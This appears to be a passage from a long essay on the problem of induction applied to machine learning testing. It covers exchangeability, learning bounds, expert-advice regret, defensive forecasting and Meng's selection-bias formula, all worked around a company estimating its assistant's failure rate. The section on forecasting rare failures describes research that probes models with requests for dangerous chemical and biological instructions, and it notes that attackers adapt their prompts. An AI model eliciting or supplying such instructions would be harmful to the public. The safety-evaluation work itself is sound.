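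*Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* applies de Finetti's reading to machine learning. It suggests that engineers who assume data are i.i.d. are expressing exchangeable beliefs, and that reality does not have to be i.i.d. for them to proceed. That is correct about the reasoning, but the forecast's success still depends on the world. If users' habits change, even a coherent forecast can be badly wrong.

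### Whether this answers Hume

Suppes reports that de Finetti thought Hume had posed the problem of induction correctly, and some of de Finetti's followers have claimed that his ideas solve it. In *Probabilism and Induction*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argues that they solve both Hume's problem and Goodman's. Jeffrey relies on a simpler result than the representation theorem. Suppose a person knows the average of the first $n$ quantities and still has the same estimate for each of $n + m$ quantities. Their estimate for the average of the last $m$ must equal the average they observed. For example, if a person knows that a die has shown 21 aces in 100 tosses, and still gives all 101 tosses the same probability of an ace, that probability must be 21%.

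To prove this, suppose the common estimate is $e$. Then the person's estimate for the average of the first $n$ quantities is also $e$, and they know this average is 0.21, so $e$ must be 0.21. Since the result follows from the axioms of probability alone, Jeffrey concludes that only the justification for those axioms is open to question.

However, the argument requires the person to give toss 101 the same estimate as the earlier tosses *after* learning how those turned out. They must also have lost track of which tosses were aces, or they would put some of the estimates at 1 and others at 0. Anyone who meets these requirements has already decided that the next toss is like the earlier ones. Clara can do the same for her own outcome, and by Jeffrey's result she must then give a 90% probability to the assistant failing on request 101.

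Jeffrey expected critics to call his position evasive and to say that if coherence is the only rule, a person guessing someone's weight may as well choose 132 pounds arbitrarily. He compared this to the saying that everything is permitted if God is dead. He replied that people do not choose their beliefs at will. He could easily say "132", but he doubted that he could believe it. This explains well why so few people are like Clara, but it does not identify anything wrong with her.

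According to Schwarz, Brian Skyrms defends a similar position. Symmetries weaker than exchangeability are enough for learning, and a person will expect past frequencies to continue for whichever outcomes their beliefs treat as exchangeable. By this standard Clara is an inductive reasoner too. Schwarz answers that the problem was to explain why someone who has seen 100 black ravens, and has no special information, ought to be confident that the next is black. A person could look at all the evidence and coherently conclude that the sun will explode before tomorrow. If the only criticism of this person is that other people's beliefs differ, Schwarz considers the supposed solution a "capitulation" to scepticism.

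In *Grades of Inductive Skepticism* (2014), Skyrms distinguishes several sceptical positions and holds that there is little to say about complete scepticism, but that more limited kinds are worth analysing. De Finetti's theorem answers one limited sceptic, since no one can consistently accept that the trials are exchangeable, have an open mind about $\theta$, and still doubt that observed frequencies are a guide to the next case. But a sceptic who doubts that the trials are exchangeable can accept the whole theorem.

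Poirier lists a solution to Hume's problem among the benefits of de Finetti's theorem, but adds that the resulting predictions are not guaranteed to be good. Hume was asking for a reason to expect good predictions. Huttegger makes the more modest claim that de Finetti justifies induction only relative to a person's assumptions, which seems right. Someone who uses the rule of succession while denying that the trials are exchangeable is inconsistent, but nothing obliges them to accept exchangeability.

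### Certainty about one's own success

A common reply to worries about arbitrary starting points is that data will eventually correct them. De Finetti saw this as the kind of objectivity science can have. Anna and the person with $a = b = 50$ disagree by 0.19 after 100 trials, but after 10,000 trials with 9,000 successes, their forecasts are 0.900 and 0.896. Even Clara comes to agree if the assistant keeps succeeding. Ben does not, because he gave no probability to any long-run rate except one half. However long a test is, someone could coherently believe that a reversal will start just after it ends.

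A stronger result holds for people whose probabilities are countably additive. This means that for any endless list of events, no two of which can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. In the version Fortini and Petrone present, a person with exchangeable beliefs must be certain, before seeing any data, that their predictions will converge to the same limit as the observed frequencies. The French mathematician Paul Lévy proved a general version in the 1930s that doesn't require exchangeability. For any hypothesis about the whole sequence, the person must be certain that their probability for it will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

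This certainty is only a feature of the person's own beliefs. Clara is as sure as Anna that her predictions will converge to the right frequencies. Gordon Belot, whose "evil twins" appeared in the no-free-lunch results, argued in 2013 that the theorem is an embarrassment for Bayesians, because it means they can't doubt that their predictions will converge, even though such modesty seems perfectly rational.

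Suppose, for example, that Dora gives a probability of one half to the hypothesis that the assistant will at some point make its last failure, spread over every possible sequence with finitely many failures. She gives the other half to the hypothesis that successes and failures follow like tosses of a fair coin. A trickster who knows this could show her only successes until she is 90% sure that the failures have ended, then a long mixture of both until she is 90% sure that they have not, and so on forever. On that sequence her opinion never settles. Dora can work this out beforehand, yet she has to give a total probability of zero to all the sequences on which her opinion fails to settle on the truth. Belot showed that for many open-minded people like her, such sequences are typical in a standard topological sense.

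De Finetti would have rejected the premise of countable additivity, which he called "unjustified and even untenable". He required only that probabilities add up for finitely many events. Adam Elga replied to Belot in 2016 that Bayesians who take this view can be modest. For example, Emil gives a probability of one half to the assistant never failing. If it does fail, he considers every request number equally likely for the first failure, so each number has probability zero. After a million successes, he still gives "never" a probability of one half, because he was already certain that any first failure would come later. If the assistant never fails, his opinion will never move towards the truth, and he knows this from the start.

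Countable additivity rules out Emil's beliefs, since probabilities of zero cannot add up to one half. Anyone who accepts it must expect that a failure, if one is coming, will probably come before some particular request. Jon Williamson has argued that betting arguments support this stronger rule too, provided that only a finite amount of money may change hands. Bayesians who accept countable additivity must be certain that they will learn the truth in the end, while those who reject it can be coherent and never learn from any number of successes. The mathematics gives neither group a reason to think that the assistant's record so far is a good guide to its future.

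### Sequences that come to an end

The representation theorem is about infinite sequences, which nobody has ever observed. For this reason, Andrei Kolmogorov thought they had no place in discussions of how probability applies to the real world. Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, shows that exchangeability and the i.i.d. assumption are equivalent as hypotheses to test when sequences are infinite, since any result that counts against one at a given level of significance counts equally against the other. The two hypotheses can differ greatly for a sequence of fixed length.

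Put seven slips of paper in a hat, numbered from 1 to 7, and draw them all without putting any back. Every order is equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, and it is certain that all seven numbers will appear. Now suppose instead that the seven numbers are i.i.d. The chance that all seven appear is greatest when each is equally likely on every draw, and it is then

$$\frac{7!}{7^7} = \frac{5{,}040}{823{,}543} \approx 0.6\%.$$

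A mixture of i.i.d. distributions cannot give an outcome a higher probability than its best member does, so no mixture can represent the draws from the hat. With 18 slips, this maximum probability falls to about 1 in 6 million, which is lower than the threshold particle physicists use to announce a discovery.

The theorem fails here because the sequence cannot be extended and remain exchangeable. An eighth number between 1 and 7 would have to repeat one of the first seven, but if the eight draws were exchangeable, any two of them would be certain to differ, as the first two are. De Finetti (1970) distinguished beliefs that a person could extend to endless further trials from beliefs that a person could extend to only one more. To reason as if there were an unknown distribution, the engineers must be willing to judge the test requests exchangeable with any number of later ones, which is a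 much stronger belief than they need for next month's traffic.

The difference matters less for pass-or-fail results. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1980 that if $N$ such results are exchangeable, a person's probabilities for any $n$ of them differ from a mixture of i.i.d. distributions by at most $2n/N$ in total variation distance. For 10,000 test results out of 10,010,000, the distance is at most 0.002. The company can therefore talk about an unknown failure rate without assuming that its service will run forever.

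That reassurance does not extend to whole requests. Suppose the 10,010,000 requests are numbered support tickets, and the assistant handles each one exactly once, in random order. The first 10,000 are certain to be different tickets, whereas 10,000 i.i.d. draws from the same collection would all be different with a probability of only about 0.7%. The engineers' beliefs about the tickets can therefore be exchangeable without being equivalent to beliefs about an unknown distribution over tickets.

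Vovk also points out that people can easily make data exchangeable by shuffling them. Engineers do this whenever they randomly split examples into a training set and a test set, and the exchangeability of those examples then follows from the procedure, without further judgement. But engineers can shuffle only the examples they have, so it remains a belief that requests users have not yet sent are exchangeable with the test set.

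## Learning guarantees without a data-generating distribution

De Finetti replaced the data-generating distribution with a person's beliefs. Some learning theorists use neither. One approach counts the ways of dividing a finite collection of cases into a training set and the rest, but it still requires a form of the inductive hypothesis. Another compares a forecaster's total errors with those of competing forecasters on whatever outcomes occur. It requires no assumption about the future, but guarantees only that the forecaster will do about as well as the best competitor.

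### Whether data about people have a true distribution

Höltgen and Williamson deny that data about people have a true distribution, but they consider one defense of the idea, which is that the true distribution is what someone would record by observing the whole population. For example, to predict whether people in the US will commit a crime within a year, one could take the population to be everyone in the country over ten or twenty years and treat a data set of a few thousand people as a sample from those millions.

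The distribution then depends on which population one chooses. If the data include many attributes, few people share any particular combination of them. The proportion of those people who commit a crime may be quite different over ten years than over twenty, and nothing makes either period the correct one. The proportion also depends on which attributes one chooses. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from statistics on women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who also considered age or diet would have found a different figure, and with enough attributes the group would contain only Jolie.

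Höltgen and Williamson also describe a lender whose records cover millions of people, only three of whom share a certain profile, with a very high income and other favourable attributes. Two of the three default, so on the whole-population view, the true probability of default for this profile is 2/3. But refusing loans to such people for that reason would be foolish, since higher incomes generally go with fewer defaults, and a fourth customer would change the ratio to 1/2 or 3/4. The population also has to include future customers, so some of the three may not have borrowed yet. A lender wants patterns that hold across many profiles, not the exact ratio in each.

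Many statisticians would reply that 2/3 is only a poor estimate of the real probability, which might be 1%. This is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that the distribution is a record of the population. The distribution is then something other than a description of the population, and its defenders have to explain what it is.

To see how much the choice of population matters, Höltgen and Williamson trained pairs of models to predict income from census data in the four largest US states. One model in each pair was trained on 2017 data, and the other on the same data plus records from 2014 to 2016. About 10% of the predictions for people in the 2018 data differed by at least 10% within a pair. The two models were about equally accurate, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between the periods. These figures are for tuned decision-tree models. Predictions differed less between coarser models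 and more between finer ones with similar accuracy.

Someone who believes in a true distribution can explain this result. Models trained on different finite samples would disagree somewhat even if the distribution existed and never changed, and it may also have changed between 2014 and 2017. The experiment is better evidence that the choice of population affects individuals than that no true distribution exists. These effects are easy to hide, as when the Austrian employment service answered critics of its model for helping to allocate training places by saying that the predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market" as far as possible.

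### The case for real distributions

Höltgen and Williamson argue that casino odds, even though games of chance are the easiest case for a realist, look objective only because extra information rarely changes them. In the 1960s the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, and they used it successfully in casinos.

Realists can also appeal to quantum mechanics, which may involve real chances. Höltgen and Williamson answer that it is compatible with determinism. Even if it isn't, tiny differences in conditions could put a coin's physical chance of heads above 50% on one toss and below 50% on the next. Physical chances of this kind would give each request its own probability of failure but would not supply a single distribution that all requests come from.

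Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, takes the realist side and defines true probabilities as those with which nature generates the data. Kim proves, under some basic assumptions, that a machine can learn them if and only if it can observe them directly, which roughly means calculating them from frequencies in the whole population. The theorem concerns true probabilities "if any" and does not show that they exist. It allows dependent data but assumes that their distribution does not change over time. So even if the realist is right, the company would need to observe requests that nobody has sent yet to learn the true probabilities.

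The realist has a much better case when somebody draws the sample with a randomising device. Suppose the company has a log of a million requests and uses a random number generator to select 10,000 of them for grading. This procedure gives every request on the log a 1% chance of selection, whatever the users are like. The log also has a definite failure rate, which graders could find by checking all million answers. The existence and sampling claims are therefore true by construction, but only for the log, since no device can yet select from next year's requests.

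The assistant falls between these cases, because its requests come from people but consist of language. Höltgen and Williamson allow that many languages may be stable enough that assuming a distribution is harmless, though they mention dialects as a possible problem. Even if the language is stable, what people ask for may still change.

### Counting splits instead of probabilities

In the nineteenth century, the statistician Adolphe Quetelet noticed that crime rates hardly changed from year to year and looked for laws of society to explain this. Höltgen and Williamson think machine learning researchers reason similarly when they conclude from stable patterns that a distribution must have produced them. Counting can explain much of the stability without assuming a distribution.

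Suppose that 10 of 20 requests fail. There are 184,756 ways to split the requests into a first and a second group of ten. In 82% of these splits, each group contains four, five or six failures, so the two failure rates differ by at most 20 percentage points. With 200 requests and 100 failures, the rates of the two halves differ by at most 20 points in about 99.7% of splits. Counting the splits requires no assumption about how probable each one is.

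Höltgen and Williamson extend this idea to learning by adapting a theorem of Vapnik's. Take a finite collection of labelled cases, choose $n$ of them for training, and leave at least as many over. Let $F$ be a set of classifiers with VC dimension $d$, so that it can label at most $d$ points in every possible way. For a classifier $f$, let $\hat{R}(f)$ be its error rate on the training cases and $R_{\text{rest}}(f)$ its error rate on the others. Then the share of all possible splits in which some classifier in $F$ has a gap

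$$|R_{\text{rest}}(f) - \hat{R}(f)| > \varepsilon$$

is less than

$$9\,\frac{(2n)^d}{d!}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/4},$$

provided that $n > 2/\varepsilon$.

The proof has three steps:

1. Imagine drawing a further $n$ cases from those left over. If a classifier's error rates on the training cases and on the rest differ by more than $\varepsilon$, then in at least half of these draws its error rates on the two samples of $n$ differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$. It is therefore enough to compare two samples of equal size.
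2. On the $2n$ cases in the two samples, the classifiers in $F$ can produce fewer than $1.5\,(2n)^d/d!$ different sets of labels, however many classifiers there are.
3. For each set of labels, only a tiny share of the ways to divide the $2n$ cases into halves gives error rates that far apart. Adding up these shares gives the bound.

For a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 training cases, the bound on the share of splits with a gap of 0.1 is less than $10^{-61}$, so practically no split is that misleading. For a gap of 0.05 the bound is about $10^{20}$, which gives no information because a share cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 5% at a gap of about 0.067. These numbers are no worse than Vapnik's, and they describe errors on cases that someone could count.

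### The one split that happens

The theorem covers all possible splits, but the company will face only one, between the requests it has already received and those it receives later. The result is useful only if this split is not one of the exceptions.

Suppose the spam filter $f$ is tested on 10,000 emails from before the labels reverse and 10,000 from after. It gets 1% of the earlier emails wrong and 99% of the later ones, which makes 10,000 errors in total. There are about $10^{6018}$ ways to split the emails into halves, and in nearly all of them the filter's error rate is close to 50% on both halves. The split by date is one of the exceptions. The theorem is therefore true of these emails, but anyone who relied on it to predict the filter's error rate on the later emails from its error rate on the earlier ones would be badly misled.

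Höltgen and Williamson note that treating every split as equally probable would require a further assumption, a form of exchangeability. Without it, a count of splits gives no reason to expect the split by date to be ordinary. Their theorem removes the claim that a distribution exists, but the sampling and persistence claims remain, combined in the assumption that the actual division into past and future is not exceptional for the classifiers in question. This assumption is the inductive hypothesis for finite populations. It is an improvement in one respect, because engineers who state it have to specify which later cases they mean and can then look for evidence about how similar populations have behaved. For income data, that evidence is discouraging, since models trained on 2014 data lost accuracy in each later year.

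### Williams's barrel

Donald Williams tried to close this gap in 1947, in the argument for induction from large samples. Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, defend it and set it out roughly as follows:

1. If 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red, and a person knows nothing else about them, that person should be 99% confident of drawing a red one.
2. Most of the possible samples of 1,000 ravens have roughly the same mix of colours as the whole raven population. This is true whatever that mix is and however large the population, as long as it is finite.
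3. Observing 1,000 ravens is like drawing one ball from a barrel that contains all these possible samples, so the observed sample probably matches the population.
4. If 95% of the sample is black, then probably about 95% of all ravens are black.

Critics have objected since the 1940s that the third step works only if every sample is equally likely to be drawn. Giaquinto, for example, wrote in 1987 that ravens of other colours might live in remote places where nobody sees them. The usual reply is that it is enough to have no reason to suspect a bias. Campbell and Franklin defend this reply by imagining a dog that picks balls out of the barrel. If we know that its trainer taught it to avoid red balls, we should not expect a red one. But the mere possibility of such training is no reason for doubt, because the dog could equally well have learned to avoid some other colour. Williams called the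 demand for a sample known to be unbiased "extortionate and self-contradictory", since meeting it would require already knowing the population.

This is a fair reply about ravens, but Campbell and Franklin accept that someone who draws balls from the top of the barrel should become less confident after learning that the top layer is unusual. The company's test requests all come from the top layer, and the income models are evidence that later layers often differ.

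The argument also supports too many conclusions. *a brief response to dr eugene earnshaw* (2017), a blog post, lists several philosophers who objected that it works as well for "grue" as for "green". Most large samples of emeralds match the population in their share of grue emeralds too. If most emeralds are found only after time $t$, a sample of green emeralds examined before $t$ must be unrepresentative in its share of either green or grue emeralds, and we cannot tell which by counting samples.

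Hacking's objection applies even when the sample is random. A method that is usually right may not be credible in each particular case. *Inductive Reasoning Under Consistency* (Campi, 2024) reports a comparison by Simone Garatti. A seller wants to certify the quality of a method before anyone has collected the data, while a buyer wants to know about the single item the method produced. Counting theorems help the seller, but a company with one finished assistant and one test result is in the buyer's position.

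Höltgen has since applied Williams's idea to calibration. Predictions are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. For example, if 100 events are each predicted at 0.6, about 60 of them should occur. If a forecaster's average error on a whole population is 0.2, at most about 10.5% of samples of 200 show an error below 0.05, and the share falls exponentially as samples grow. Höltgen does not present this result as a solution to the problem of induction, and says that its use depends on having reason to believe that the sample is unbiased.

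### Competing with the best expert

In prediction with expert advice, outcomes arrive one at a time and may follow any pattern or none. *The exponentially weighted average forecaster in geodesic spaces of non-positive curvature* (2020) describes the usual set-up. In each round, a forecaster receives predictions from several experts, which can be people or programs, and makes its own prediction before learning the outcome. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best-performing expert. The aim is to keep regret small for every possible sequence of outcomes and advice.

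A standard method gives each expert the weight

$$w_i = e^{-\eta L_i},$$

where $L_i$ is the expert's total loss so far and $\eta$ is a number called the learning rate. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) credits the method to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. If $\eta = 0.043$, an expert with 54 more failures than another has about a tenth of its weight. In each round the forecaster picks an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and copies its prediction.

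Suppose there are $N$ experts, $T$ rounds and losses between 0 and 1. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates a theorem from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, which says that the expected regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{T\eta}{8}.$$

The best choice of $\eta$ reduces this to $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. The expectation is only over the forecaster's own random choices, so the bound holds without any assumption about the world.

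To prove the bound, one follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at $N$. In a round where the forecaster's expected loss is $\ell$, the sum shrinks at least to $e^{-\eta\ell + \eta^2/8}$ times its previous value. But the sum can never be smaller than the weight of the best expert, $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is that expert's total loss. If $\hat{L}$ is the forecaster's total expected loss, then after $T$ rounds

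$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le N e^{-\eta \hat{L} + T\eta^2/8}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the theorem. Heavy losses for the forecaster therefore imply heavy losses for every expert.

For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107. Choosing $\eta$ this well requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) removes this requirement by letting the learning rate fall over time, and gives a bound of $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, or about 152.

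Suppose the company runs ten versions of its assistant and grades all their answers to each request before the next request arrives. If the best version fails on 100 of 10,000 requests, the forecaster's expected number of failures is at most 207. If the best version fails on 6,000, the limit is 6,107. The theorem holds in both cases and cannot be used to predict which will occur.

### Meta-induction as an answer to Hume

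The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used such results to justify induction. PhilPapers lists his approach beside Norton's material theory among recent systematic work on the problem. It treats methods of prediction as the experts, including ordinary induction, counterinduction and the pronouncements of a clairvoyant. A meta-inductivist weights these methods by their past success. The argument then has two stages:

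1. In every possible world, however irregular, the meta-inductivist does nearly as well in the long run as the best available method. This is a mathematical theorem, so it does not presuppose that nature is uniform.
2. In the actual world, ordinary induction has so far predicted better than its rivals. The meta-inductivist therefore has a reason to rely on it now.

The regret bound improves on Reichenbach's defence because it holds at every finite stage and does not require frequencies to have a limit. Induction and counterinduction can each support themselves by their own rule, but comparing them on the same record of errors gives a reason to choose between them.

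However, like the bound for Solomonoff's method, this bound does not restrict when the errors happen. More seriously, the first stage guarantees success only if some available method succeeds. Schurz's argument is a real achievement because it gives a reason to think that no available method will do much better than induction, but Hume asked for a reason to expect that induction will work. A company cannot use Schurz's argument to forecast 100,000 failures.

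Goodman's riddle also arises in the choice of experts. Suppose that one of ten spam filters always works the same way, while the other nine reverse their labels on the first day of 2030. Until then, all ten have the same record and so the same weight. On that day the forecaster follows a reversing filter with probability 90%. If the correct labels do not change and $\eta = 0.043$, the ordinary filter needs about 51 emails to reach half the total weight, and the forecaster makes about 54 more errors than that filter before fully recovering. This is within the bound. But the record before 2030 gave no reason to prefer the ordinary filter, so anyone who did prefer it would have to give it a larger starting weight, which is an inductive bias.

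### Correcting past errors

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys a related family of methods that Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced in 2005. A defensive forecaster chooses each prediction to offset its past errors, so that its overall score will be good whatever happens next.

In the simplest example, a forecaster predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s and wants the average of its predictions to match the average of the outcomes. It keeps a running total of outcomes minus predictions. If the total is above zero, it has predicted too few 1s, so it predicts 1. Otherwise it predicts 0. Because the total starts at 0, the forecaster first predicts 0 and then repeats the previous outcome in each later round. After $T$ rounds, the two averages differ by at most $1/T$ for any sequence.

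If the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, this forecaster is wrong in every round after the first. It still meets its target almost perfectly, because it predicts the right number of 1s.

As another example, suppose a company wants upper limits on the cost of each request that are correct 90% of the time. A defensive forecaster can announce the highest possible cost in nine rounds out of ten and zero in the tenth. If every request costs something, the forecaster achieves the 90% target without looking at any costs. Perdomo and Recht use such cases to argue that some measures of performance are too easy to game. They also describe stricter versions that require the right proportion of correct limits within many groups of cases.

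More elaborate defensive forecasters can produce well-calibrated probabilities even for outcomes that an opponent chooses after seeing the forecasts. For many purposes, one can treat these outcomes as if they came from tossing coins with the predicted biases, although no coins were tossed. Good calibration is therefore not evidence that a data-generating distribution exists.

The same approach gives a strong regret bound for expert advice. When the loss is the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, total regret with $N$ experts is at most $(\ln N)/2$ over any number of rounds, or about 1.15 for 10 experts. But Perdomo and Recht stress that such predictions are only as good as the baseline they are compared with, and that "no algorithm can guarantee the future will look like the past". In their view, calculating a past rate only summarizes what has happened, and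 using it as a forecast requires a separate inductive assumption.

They also think that calibration has little value beyond giving people a shared way to read forecasts. Höltgen disagrees, and gives the example of a person who loses 1 unit by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting wet without one. This person should take an umbrella whenever the forecast probability of rain is above 25%. If it rains on the predicted share of days at each forecast level, no other threshold would have led to a smaller total loss. This is a good argument for calibrated forecasts. But Höltgen agrees that a defensive forecaster often predicts little more than the average rate for each group of cases, which leaves people less able to tell wet days from dry ones.

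### A fixed model left to run

The regret bounds apply to a forecaster that keeps seeing the correct outcomes and adjusting its weights. The company plans to release one fixed assistant, and nobody will grade most of its 10 million answers. The company could use the weighting method during the test and then release the version with the largest weight, but the bound wouldn't cover any requests after the last graded one. The standard way to convert a regret bound into a bound on a fixed predictor's later errors assumes i.i.d. data.

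Continued feedback does not always bring a quick recovery either. Suppose the only two experts are the spam filter $f$ and a filter that always gives the opposite label, and the correct labels reverse after 10,000 emails. By then $f$ has made 100 errors and the opposite filter 9,900. The opposite filter needs another 10,000 emails to catch up, and the forecaster gets nearly all of them wrong. Each expert makes 10,000 errors over the 20,000 emails, so the forecaster's regret is small even though half its predictions were wrong. The forecaster would have done far better with a third expert that followed $f$ for the first 10,000 emails and then reversed its labels, but someone would have had to include that expert in advance.

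The company could get closer to the conditions of the theorem by keeping several versions available and grading their answers to a random selection of live requests. These requests would be a fair sample of current traffic, whatever users were doing, and the company could shift traffic towards the versions that were failing least. But if every version failed on a new kind of request, the forecaster would fail on it too, and those failures would add nothing to its regret.

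## What a passed test says about later use

Suppose the company repairs its assistant, tests it on 10,000 fresh requests and finds no failures. The observed failure rate is 0%, and the usual formula for the standard error also gives 0, because it multiplies by the observed rate. But the next 10 million requests could include thousands of failures even if the inductive hypothesis is true, and far more if it is false.

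### No failures in 10,000 tests

Assume first that the test requests and the later ones are i.i.d. from the same distribution. The earlier cap on any kind of request that is missing from a sample then applies to failures too. It is the failure rate $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}.$$

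The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. At that maximum rate, 10 million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

That number is an upper limit, not a forecast. Someone like Anna, who judges all the requests exchangeable and starts from a uniform $F$, would put the chance of failure on the next request at 1 in 10,002 and expect about 1,000 failures in 10 million. She would put the chance of no failures in those 10 million at about 1 in 1,000.

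More testing lowers the cap slowly. To bring it down to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the company would need 30 million tests without a failure, three times as many requests as the assistant will receive. The cap also applies only to a single attempt. If the company keeps making repairs that do nothing, and tests each version on fresh requests, a version with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing each time. After 14 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is slightly more than half.

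### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A pass-or-fail grade doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that drew a safe answer in the test may have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by having the model answer the request many times. If the dangerous answer is one particular sentence, they can also compute the chance directly from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word.

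They found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. An invented example shows the pattern. Suppose that 1 in 100 test requests has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, while the requests have become ten times rarer. If it shrinks by another third at each further step, the probabilities are:

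| How rare the request is | Elicitation probability (at least) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 6 |

If the assistant answers each request once, these probabilities add up to about 0.013 expected failures in a test of 10,000 requests and about 13 in 10 million uses. The assistant would almost certainly pass the test and then almost certainly fail at least once in later use. Yet the test contained enough information to forecast the later failures far more precisely than a cap of 3,000 failures does.

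To make such forecasts, Jones and colleagues give each request the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is now its elicitation probability. The pattern becomes a straight line when they plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

They tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts of the single highest elicitation probability came that close 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error because they make a system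 look safer than it is. Earlier work by Wu and Hilton in 2024 forecast only the probability that a model produces one specified token (a word or part of a word) in response to artificially generated prompts.

The method is less cautious than the rule of three because it assumes that the line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this assumption for collections up to about a thousand times larger than the test, and the company's later traffic is larger than its test by about the same factor. But ten scores are few for fitting a line, and they carry no information about a dangerous kind of request that the test happened to miss, as with the mixtures described earlier. The forecasts also depend on the persistence claim, and Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their requests to the model and that users may put it to new uses once they learn what it can do.

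### When the test is not a random sample

If the inductive hypothesis is false, the engineers need to know how far the test result could be from the truth. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this. It is about a finite population, so let $N$ be the number of requests in total, including both the $n$ in the test and all the later ones. For each request $i$, let $R_i$ be 1 if it was in the test and 0 if not, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the assistant fails on it and 0 if not. Then

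$$\bar{e}_{\text{test}} - \bar{e}_{\text{all}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma,$$

where the left-hand side is the failure rate in the test minus the failure rate in the whole population. On the right, $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the test and being a failure, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors over the whole population.

To prove the formula, we pick one of the $N$ requests at random, so the chance of picking a test request is $f = n/N$. The failure rate in the test is the average of $R_i e_i$ over all $N$ requests, divided by $f$. Subtracting the overall failure rate leaves the covariance of $R$ and $e$, divided by $f$. This covariance is the correlation of $R$ and $e$ times their standard deviations, $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ and $\sigma$. Dividing by $f$ gives the formula.

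This proof doesn't require i.i.d. data or even a data-generating distribution, because the random pick is only a way of writing averages. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, therefore apply the identity to the errors of trained models to describe sampling bias and distribution shift in terms of cases that someone could count.

Suppose there are 10 million requests in all, 10,000 of them in the test, and the assistant fails on 5% of the whole population. Then $\sigma = \sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.218$ and the square root in the formula is about 31.6. If $\rho = -0.005$, the gap is

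$$-0.005 \times 31.6 \times 0.218 \approx -0.034,$$

or 3.4 percentage points. The test would show a failure rate of about 1.6%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 1.8%, while the true rate was 5%.

Even a correlation of magnitude 0.005 corresponds to strong selection in this example. The test would contain about 156 of the 500,000 requests on which the assistant fails and 9,844 of the 9.5 million it handles well, so a failing request would be less than a third as likely to be in the test as a successful one. With these totals, the correlation cannot go below about $-0.0073$, where the test contains no failing requests. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a 5% failure rate across all requests.

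The correlation can also be positive. If the engineers had collected requests they expected to cause trouble and $\rho$ were $+0.005$, the test would have shown 8.4%, and the assistant would do better in use than in the test.

Random sampling works because it keeps the correlation tiny. In a simple random sample, its typical size is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, or about 0.0003 for 10 million requests. This shrinks as the population grows, which is why 10,000 random requests are about as informative about a billion requests as about 10 million. Selection can produce a correlation that does not shrink. If it stays at 0.005, the error is about 16 times the standard error of a random sample for 10 million requests, and about 158 times for a billion.

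Meng also expresses the loss of accuracy as an effective sample size, the number of random cases that would give an equally accurate average. For the company's 10,000 requests, it is about 40. Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election, where people who planned to vote for Donald Trump were slightly less likely to report it in a large survey. The correlation was about $-0.005$, so 2.3 million such answers would have given an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

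The engineers cannot estimate $\rho$ from the test because every request in it has $R_i = 1$, so they have no excluded requests to compare with the included ones. Meng suggests using values from similar past cases where the true result later became known, such as earlier elections. The company could likewise compare its earlier assistants' test results with their failure rates in use. This would give it a realistic range for $\rho$ if the next release resembles the earlier ones. That resemblance is another inductive assumption, but the engineers can at least see what evidence it depends on.

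### Checking live requests at random

The company cannot randomly sample requests that nobody has sent, but after release it can randomly choose which live requests to check. In 2020, two AI safety researchers discussed what these checks achieve, in response to a proposal by a third, Paul Christiano.

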